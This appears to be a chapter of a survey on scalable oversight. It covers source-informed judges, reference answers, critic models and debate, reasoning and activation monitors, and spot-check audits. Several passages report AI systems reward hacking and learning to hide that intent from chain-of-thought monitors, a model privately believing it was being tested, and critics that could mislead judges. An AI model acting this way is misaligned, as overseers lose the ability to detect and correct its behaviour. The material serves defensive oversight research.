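Most of a source is irrelevant to any particular claim. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. It raised somewhat more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36. When it saw only the other 89% of the source, it raised nearly three times as many.

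A judge with a few relevant sentences did almost as well as one that could read the whole source, which fits the idea of a local knowledge advantage well. But someone still needs the whole source to find those sentences. The method is also better suited to errors in what an answer asserts than to omissions. If a summary leaves out an important warning, it contains no claim close to that warning.

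Giving the judge a document that belonged to a different answer raised its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while giving it the correct document lowered them to 7.5. Burying the correct document among ten irrelevant ones did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by at most 5 points. The easiest improvement was to number the sentences of the source and require the judge to cite one for each complaint, which cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and hardly affected how many errors it found.

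A judge without the right information can also make a system's work worse if the system acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this with responses that had to meet requirements a program could check, such as a length limit. The original responses met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after the models revised them using complaints from a judge that had not seen the instructions. Models simply told to revise reached 87%, and those given complaints from a judge that had seen the instructions reached 88%. With the uninformed complaints, the models met 90 requirements they had previously missed but failed 331 they had previously met. A judge that saw the user's request with the requirements removed did nearly as much harm.

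Before running most of these experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions, many of them derived from cybernetics and information theory. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written. They tested 81. Only 32 met the numerical target, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Every attempt to use information theory to predict how much the source would help on an individual item failed or found nothing. The test with 11% of the source also missed its target, because of the extra false alarms. Broad comparisons held up better, including the one between judges with and without the source. The theory explains why a missing source must hurt in the worst case, but so far it has been a poor guide to the size of the harm in any particular case.

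### Preparing a key in advance

An answer key is useful because somebody only has to do the hard part once. Wei describes this as improving the asymmetry of verification by researching the task beforehand. Anyone with the key can check the final answer to a competition problem in seconds, and good test cases make it similarly easy to check a program that would be tedious to read.

Suppose that preparing a key takes K minutes, and that checking one answer takes C minutes without the key and c minutes with it. For n answers, the key saves time when

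K + nc < nC, or n > K / (C − c).

If an answer key takes an hour to write and cuts each check from ten minutes to one, it saves time overall from the seventh answer on. An expert has to write the key, but a less skilled person or a cheap model can then use it to check answers.

The preparation can be incomplete. In another of Wei's examples, the task is to name any Dutch soccer player. A list of famous ones helps, but an answer that isn't on the list may still be right. By contrast, a program that fails a correct test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong, like the program in the last section that turned decimals into whole numbers.

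### A small judge with a good key

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps judges of different strength. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers discarded the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, and with one a person had written or corrected.

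They scored the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If pₒ is the share of answers on which judge and analysts agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
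| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 0.63 as a judge when it had human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. When the judges instead had to pick the correct one of two answers, GPT-4o scored higher with its own references (0.64) than Qwen did with human ones (0.56), but the difference was within the margin of error. Both models have long been superseded, but the comparison depends more on the gap between the two judges than on their absolute level.

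A human reference answer helped most where the judge lacked the knowledge to answer the question itself. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa as a judge was 0.21 with no reference answer, 0.24 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.67 with a human reference. An overall score can hide this weakness if the judge can answer most of the questions. This matters for oversight because the questions a judge cannot answer are often the ones on which it needs to check a stronger system.

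An answer key has to be correct to be useful. Krumdick and colleagues took 40 of their questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test whose reference answers came from GPT-4, and found that 15 of those answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. They also tested reference answers with deliberate mistakes on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average kappa was 0.21 with these answers, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with the reference answer to a different question.

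However, a person does not have to write the key. In the same comparison, references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct gave 0.61, while human-written ones gave 0.69, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### One good answer among many

The questions in *No Free Labels* had a single correct answer, but a reference can mislead a judge on tasks that allow many good answers. In the experiment on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge a summary that a person had written from the same article. Adding this summary to the article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 77% to 62% and raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. With the human summary alone, the judge scored 55%, about the same as with neither text.

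The likely reason is that two accurate summaries can select different facts. When a summary includes a fact the reference leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference treats it as unsupported, even if the article supports it. On a set of questions with one correct answer each, the same judge scored 92% with the reference answer, 85% with the background text and 65% with neither. Part of the 92% is easy to get, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

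Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, nonetheless found that references helped on open-ended tasks. GPT-4o wrote a reference for each task, and 11 weaker models judged which of two responses was better. The judges agreed with human annotators 72.3% of the time under a standard prompt, and 79.1% with the references and detailed instructions for using them. Agreement was 74.0% when the references were added to the standard prompt without those instructions, and 73.7% with similar instructions but no references, so most of the gain required both.

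One of the five datasets consisted of summaries, and references helped there too, so summarization alone does not explain the conflict with the earlier result. The explanation may be that the judge compares two responses in one task and accepts or rejects each sentence in the other. Both responses in a pair will usually differ from the reference in harmless ways, so a judge that penalizes such differences will penalize both. A judge that does the same when assessing individual sentences may reject acceptable ones. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

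### Judges that do not accept the key

A reference also has no effect if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judge models false reference answers, for instance by replacing a famous goalkeeper's name with somebody else's. The judges had to mark an answer as correct if it matched the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true reference to 49.8% with a false one, often because it rejected answers that plainly matched.

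Newer reasoning models did far better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the version that does not. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step gave mixed results. On the science questions, it made the problem worse when the false answer was absurd and somewhat better when it was plausible.

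These judges were right about the facts, even though they were breaking the rules. The worrying case for oversight is a judge that rejects a correct key because it believes something false, and the evidence on that case is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues found that, on questions a judge had answered wrongly, it graded about as accurately when the reference was the true answer as when the reference was its own mistaken answer. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o also made good use of human references on questions it had got wrong. But models may hold only weak beliefs on such questions, and a judge with a confident false belief could be harder to correct.

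### When people look for the information themselves

An overseer without a key can try to find the relevant facts. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants first rated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw the answer of a 2023 GPT-4 model, with a warning that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also had a list of points to look into, written by the same model.

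The model was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they had the list. They would have done as well by accepting every answer the model gave. On average, research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right.

Many participants took it as a good sign that nothing they found contradicted the model. How much this should count depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose a non-expert finds an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If they find none, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 75% to 78%. The list of points did little to improve the search. Experts who looked at the lists for questions the model had got wrong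 judged only 39% of the points likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined transcripts from the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could consult a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6). This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy beats both the person and the model, but it catches none of the model's errors on questions the person cannot answer. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

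The pattern did not appear on the reading comprehension questions, where participants could check the model's quotations against the story. The freelancers had access to the whole internet but did not know which page would settle the question.

### Reading the system's reasoning

An overseer can also learn where an answer came from by reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. In Christiano's example of the agent that copies from a book, the overseer cannot see the copying in the finished story but might find the book mentioned in the reasoning.

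Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested this on programming tasks at OpenAI. The models they were training sometimes resorted to reward hacking. A monitor model that read their reasoning caught this much more reliably than one that saw only the actions and the final result. GPT-4o worked well as a monitor for a stronger reasoning model because it only had to recognize a plan to cheat, not solve the task.

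This advantage lasts only as long as the model writes such plans down. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model kept cheating and learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

Google reported a similar effect in October 2026. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

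If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Somebody who relied on the reasoning would have seen a small improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed about level. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

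Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalizes it, because a model that can solve a problem internally needs to write less down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

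### Translating internal activity into text

While a language model works, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. These contain information that the model may never write down, but a person cannot read them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method for turning activations into text.

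Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives an activation x and writes a description of it, V(x). The second, R, receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it as R(V(x)). Training rewards the pair for making R(V(x)) as close to x as possible, so V's description has to include enough information about x for R to recover it.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which an overseer could not have learned from the written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviour, and the agents that could read the descriptions did better than those that could not.

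The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so V and R could in principle use phrases differently from how a human reader would understand them. Both also start as copies of the model that the overseer wants to check. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is becoming practical and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

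### Somebody must have the information first

All of these advantages depend on information that somebody already has. Writing an answer key requires a person or model that can solve the problem, and writing tests requires someone who knows what the program should do. If a model writes the key, as in *No Free Labels*, people still have to confirm that the key is right, which may be no easier than checking the system's answer directly.

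An overseer can check summaries, translations and answers based on retrieved passages against their source documents. A proposal for a new experiment has no such document. When the system picks its own sources, an overseer who reads them can tell whether the answer agrees with them, but not whether the system left out a better source that disagrees. An overseer with access to the system's reasoning and internal activity can use them for any task, but they reveal what the system treats as true, which may be false.

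For some questions, the information does not exist yet. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

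## When does a critic model help the overseer?

People can often recognize an error that they would never have found, like the laypeople in Christiano's example who recognized malicious code once they knew where to look. An overseer can therefore use a critic, a model that looks for errors in an answer and reports them to the judge.

### From every input to one input

A programming problem that Elasky and colleagues used shows how a critic can help. It involves trees, which are diagrams whose points branch out from a single root. Each point's count is the number of points below it plus one for itself, and the tree's total is the sum of these counts. Three points in a chain have a total of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, while a root with two points directly below it has a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Given n points and a total s, a program has to build a tree with that total or report that none exists.

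One model wrote a program to build a tree with n points and a given total. The program rejected any total below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so for three points it wrongly accepted 3 and 4. A weaker model, acting as judge, traced the program by hand on the examples in the problem description, where it worked, and approved it. In another run, the judge also read a critic's objection that the smallest total is 2n − 1. The judge derived this minimum itself, tried three points with a total that was too small, found that the program built a tree anyway, and rejected the program.

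Without the critic, the judge had to decide whether the program worked on every possible input, and there were far too many to try. The critic's objection narrowed this to one input. The judge still had to trace the program correctly on that input, but it did not have to find the input itself.

### What it means when nobody finds a flaw

A single input on which a program fails proves the program is wrong. Other confirmed flaws prove less, because the conclusion may not depend on them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to plant errors in worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. Of the 95 flawed solutions they kept, four still reached the right answer.

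Finding no flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one, as it was for the freelancers who researched a model's answers online. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the critic and judge never confirm a flaw in a right answer. If they expose half of the wrong answers, 67% of the remaining answers are right. For 95% of the remaining answers to be right, they would have to expose about 95% of the wrong ones. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the critic misses a flaw before it can treat a report of no flaws as strong evidence that an answer is right.

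### Hidden flaws in summaries

In an early OpenAI experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People then looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

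People shown critiques may accept bad ones, so the writers of some summaries deliberately made them misleading and recorded the flaw they had hidden. Readers working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and readers with critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers considered 73% of the complaints valid in one group and 71% in the other, so the extra complaints were not just noise. But even the assisted readers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. By the same calculation as above, a reader who starts at even odds and finds nothing should be only 65% confident in the summary with critiques, and 58% without them.

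A critic can only help with flaws that it reports, and the models that Saunders and colleagues tested seemed to detect more flaws than they reported. The researchers had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other had the model criticize each summary and asked people how serious the flaws were. The two methods should have worked about equally well if the model could put everything it detected into words, but the estimates picked better summaries, and their lead did not shrink in larger models. Among simpler tasks, the estimates also did better on 3-SAT problems, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

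A model can accurately estimate a summary's quality without finding a flaw in it. For example, it may predict from a careless writer's style that the summary is poor. That prediction gives the judge no specific flaw to check.

Critiques can also reveal problems that such estimates miss. If nobody knows about a security hole, people will label programs that contain it as safe, and a model trained to predict those labels will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole in a way people can confirm.

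### Bugs that do not exist

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. Training then rewarded the kinds of critiques they preferred.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did after its specialized training.

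CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, so about three quarters of the reports made no substantial difference. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they substantially lowered the rating in 6% of cases. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

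CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial details much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch a real bug but also to report a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and giving longer ones a larger or smaller bonus, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. Critiques that contractors wrote by editing CriticGPT's were about as thorough as those from CriticGPT alone and contained fewer false claims.

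The programs in this study were short. In a large program, many lines can together cause an error, so the critic has no single place to flag.

### Five pairs of models

The contractors who worked with CriticGPT were programmers. Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic also helps when the judge is a weaker model than the one it checks. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples.

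In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer as the proposer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave its reasons. Because the critic could agree, the setup was closer to a second opinion than to a contest. After two rounds of argument between proposer and critic, the weaker model, as judge, gave a verdict. The judge always saw the whole problem and answer, so the critic had no hidden document to draw on. This setup was compared with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody replies.

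The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critics' scores follow from the published counts of their verdicts.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with first critique | Full debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +14.0 points |
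| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.2 points |

Three pairs gained 14 to 16 points in macro-F1, and the other two showed no clear change. In those three, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved by the judge fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Macro-F1 depends partly on how often a judge approves, but balanced accuracy also rose by 13 to 14 points.

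The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself, and the judge sometimes reported bugs in correct programs. A simpler prompt raised the judge's score in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but barely changed its score in debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every condition. Elasky and colleagues did not try the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, so the gains there may also be partly due to the instructions.

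Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that critique agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full exchange. Extra text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. When a second consultant wrote and defended its own answer on the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge did not clearly improve, and the smaller one got worse.

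Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results with smaller models. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The largest failure was on coding tasks where GPT-5-mini played two debaters, each with its own wrong answer. The judge, GPT-5-nano, was right in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% in consultancy, apparently because it assumed that one of the two confident debaters had to be right. In the later paper, Elasky and colleagues say judges approved so many wrong answers because the benchmark had flaws. They found unclear instructions, faulty tests or similar problems in 57% of its tasks.

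### The critic has to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The first is that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone. This difference, called the critic-judge gap, was 12 to 19 points in the pairs where the critic helped. In the other pairs, the smaller Qwen critic did about as well as its judge, and the gpt-oss critic did worse.

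The generator-verifier gap compares the stronger model's accuracy at checking answers with its own accuracy at solving the problems, and leaves out the judge's accuracy. The gap was positive in all five pairs, so a positive gap could not show where a critic would help. In the gpt-oss pair, for example, the larger model solved 68% of the programming problems and, as a critic, gave the right verdict on 80% of the answers, which is a gap of 12 points. But the smaller model was already right on 83% of the answers when it judged alone, so the critic was no better at checking than the judge.

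The size of the gap may still be informative, since it was 16 to 28 points in the three pairs that gained and 11 to 12 points in the other two. A threshold between 12 and 16 points separates the groups perfectly, but there are only five pairs, and nobody could have known where to put that threshold before seeing the results, whereas the critic-judge gap has a natural threshold at zero.

Another test fits this explanation. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the critic's own model, the score without a critique rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score with the first critique stayed at 0.85. The critique therefore added under 5 points instead of more than 18. Even so, the smaller judge with a critique scored higher than the larger judge alone.

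### The judge has to check the critique

The second condition is that the judge verifies the critique rather than just summarizing it. Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and marked whether the judge did any checking of its own. In the three successful pairs, judges that had seen the first critique checked the answer in at least 97% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in only 16% when it also saw the critique. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 61% to 25%. No human double-checked these labels, but the drops are large.

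One gpt-oss transcript shows how a judge can fail to use a good critique. A program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0, and the critic pointed out that it failed on this input. The judge then wrote a table that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Tracing the program on that one input would have revealed the error.

The evidence for this second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show how much each matters. All three successful judges scored within three points of their critics, so a judge that simply copied its critic would also have produced the scores in the table. In an analysis the researchers added in June 2026, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall on the programming problems of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.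 Part of this drop probably reflects harder questions, but the researchers concluded that the judge was likely approving whatever the critic approved.

Copying works well enough when the critic is reliable, and reliability varied with the task. On the logic puzzles, 92% of the Opus critic's objections and 97% of the Gemini critic's were to wrong answers. On code, a third of the smaller Qwen critic's objections were to correct programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily write a plausible but false account of what a program does, whereas a false rule for a puzzle conflicts with the worked examples. Copying becomes much more dangerous if training gives the critic an incentive to mislead the judge.

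The June update also added mathematics problems for the three pairs that had worked on code. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and, this time, for gpt-oss, but not clearly for the smaller Qwen pair. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 in debate, 0.68 in consultancy and 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so debate came out ahead only because consultancy lowered the judge's score. The larger Qwen judge improved from 0.64 with only the answer to 0.71 with the first critique.

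The sample is small, with five pairs of models, three of them tested on two subjects, and fewer than 50 wrong answers from each logic pair. Every critic came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may share blind spots.

### Testing a critic before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using it. Both of their conditions can become part of such a test:

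1. Collect answers from the system that the judge will oversee, with known verdicts and plenty of wrong answers among them.
2. Have the judge and the critic classify each answer separately. If the critic is not clearly better, it is unlikely to help.
3. Show the judge the critic's reports and count how many more wrong answers it rejects, and how many more right ones.
4. Swap some reports for false ones that praise wrong answers or describe invented flaws in right ones. A judge that checks should keep most of its correct verdicts, while one that copies will change them.

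The last step goes further than reading transcripts, because a judge can write something that looks like checking without doing any. The reliability of the result also depends heavily on the number of wrong answers. Suppose the judge approves 30% of them alone and 20% with the critic's help. With 100 wrong answers, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points if the two results are independent, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 400, the standard error is about three points.

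A critic can still pass this test by reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* can help detect this because experts marked the actual errors. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, Python programs, and a mixed set of questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For the science questions, specialists, most of them with doctorates, edited flawed solutions until they might fool a non-expert with internet access, while keeping one clear first error. In the final version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) separately scored whether models recognized a flawed solution and whether they named the same error as the expert.

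A model can correctly say whether a program works but give a faulty argument for its answer. While building the Python dataset, Recchia and colleagues collected 648 arguments by GPT-4 that reached the right answer, and expert programmers found problems in 323 of them. A critic that objects to a nonexistent bug may earn full marks if the program contains a different bug, but a judge who checks the objection won't find the bug it describes.

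Expert labels can also be unreliable. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their main results. Many of the flaws in the datasets come from GPT-4 or from people editing its work, and a current system may make different mistakes. The datasets are good for practising the test, but a developer would still need labelled answers from its own system.

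### Are critiques of critiques easier still?

If a judge cannot tell whether a critique is right, it could ask for a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the idea that checking is easier than producing, and proposes that criticizing a critique is easier than criticizing the original answer. It tested this with people evaluating other people's work, people evaluating AI output, and models evaluating models, going as far as a critique of a critique of a critique, and reports that the results support the hypothesis.

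Complexity theory gives one reason to expect longer chains to help. Saunders and colleagues compare a judge who can check answers directly with the class NP, where the question is whether some answer passes a quick check. With a critic, the question becomes whether there is an answer a such that the judge can confirm no critique c of it:

∃a ∀c: the judge rejects c.

With critiques of critiques, every critique c only has to have a reply r that the judge can confirm:

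∃a ∀c ∃r: the judge accepts r as a refutation of c.

Most computer scientists expect each added level of critique to let the judge settle harder questions, even though the judge still makes only one quick check at the end. The comparison assumes that the models find a valid critique or reply whenever one exists.

Real models fall well short of that. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer's reply to the critic was in effect a critique of a critique, and the later rounds added almost nothing. In one exchange, the critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and reported a bug. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. For the smaller Qwen pair, the later rounds turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, with no gain in macro-F1. Nobody had trained these models to criticize critiques, so training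 might change the result.

Saunders and colleagues also had a model rate its own critiques, then used the rating of the best one to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. This worked less well than the model's direct estimate of whether the summary contained a flaw, no matter how many critiques the model wrote.

Some questions do not get easier at each step. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a judge asks how to solve climate change, and assessing the answer raises complex economic questions whose answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

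## How much can a few spot checks catch?

A critic saves the overseer from searching for errors, but it may miss some. An overseer who can judge any part of the work, but doesn't have time to judge all of it, can instead use spot checks, which means checking a small part of the work in full. An auditor who examines 60 of a company's 10,000 invoices can draw conclusions about the whole set, though not about any particular invoice left unexamined.

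### The chance of finding an error

Suppose that a share f of the items in a large body of work is bad, and that the overseer checks n random items without misjudging any. The chance of finding at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the items are bad, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are bad, it takes 299. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of items, so 299 checks are about as informative for a million items as for 100,000. An overseer who recognizes only half of the bad items they check needs about twice as many checks, 119 instead of 59 when 5% are bad.

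Random checks are much worse at finding a single error. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, the conclusion may be false too, but 20 random checks will miss that step 98% of the time. The overseer would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Checks that miss most cheating can still discourage it if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that undetected cheating gains 1, and that an overseer audits 5% of the work and recognizes any cheating in it. A cheater gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses the penalty P in the other 5%, so cheating loses on average when

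0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × P < 0, or P > 19.

With an audit rate of 1%, the penalty must exceed 99.

Saunders applies this reasoning to an agent that writes an analysis from the books in a library and must not copy from them. The overseer compares the analysis with a few books chosen at random. If the library has 10,000 books and the overseer can read ten, the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching copying from one book, so the penalty must be more than 999 times the gain.

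A person can fear a penalty such as a fine in advance, but a model's penalty is a very low reward during training, and the training algorithm can only react to penalties the model has received. If the model copies in 500 essays, there is a 61% chance that the overseer catches none of them, in which case all 500 earn the full reward. Saunders avoids this problem by assuming that the agent correctly understands how the overseer sets rewards, but a real model might learn to copy long before it receives its first penalty.

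After training, developers can no longer penalize the model by reducing its reward, though they can still retrain it or stop using it if they catch it cheating. A larger penalty also doesn't help if the overseer flags honest and copied essays equally often, because it lowers the expected reward for both by the same amount and so adds no incentive for honest work.

Saunders also points out side effects. An agent that is unsure whether its analysis resembles a book it hasn't read may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer books could resemble that analysis. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to break the rules.

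### Rewarding careful graders

Spot checks can also encourage effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade each other's essays. Some grading schemes reward students for agreeing with their classmates, but students can also agree by all grading on length and grammar, which takes almost no effort compared with reading the essays carefully. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on the grades students report can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward, unless its designer knows in advance how the students' impressions are distributed.

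Their alternative is to have teaching assistants regrade a share p of the essays. On those, a student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant, and on the rest it is a fixed amount. Let H be a careful student's average reward on a regraded essay, L a superficial student's, and c the cost of careful reading in the same units. Careful grading pays when

pH − c ≥ pL, or p ≥ c / (H − L).

If careful reading costs 1 point and the average rewards are 8 and 3, the assistants have to regrade 20% of the essays.

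Gao and colleagues examined schemes that also reward classmates for agreeing with each other on the essays that aren't spot-checked. They proved that, in all of these schemes, the added reward never lowers the share of essays that must be checked and can raise it. When everyone else grades by length, a student who starts to read carefully loses the reward for agreement, and the spot checks have to make up for that loss as well. The same risk exists when developers reward models for agreeing with each other.

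### Choosing what to check

An overseer can target some checks instead of choosing them all at random. If ten of a company's 1,000 payments account for most of the money, it makes sense to check all ten and sample the rest. The overseer can also start with answers that the system reports low confidence in, that two models disagree on, or that a critic has flagged. All of these choices can miss errors that the system makes confidently and other models share, so some random checks are still necessary. Gao and colleagues suggest letting the graders' own reports influence which essays to check, and *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies this idea.

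Targeted checks distort estimates of the overall error rate because they include too many doubtful answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by grouping answers by the model's reported confidence, sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by group size. Suppose a model is confident about 90% of its answers, and samples show that 95% of those and 40% of the others are right. Its overall accuracy is then about 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. Even badly exaggerated confidence doesn't bias this estimate, because it is used only to sort the answers.

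Choi and colleagues simulated such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions. With 200 labels, sorting the answers into groups by confidence gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more labels, and 4.6 when every group received the same number. Plain random sampling would have given about 2.8, so sorting helped a little in the first case and made the estimate worse in the second.

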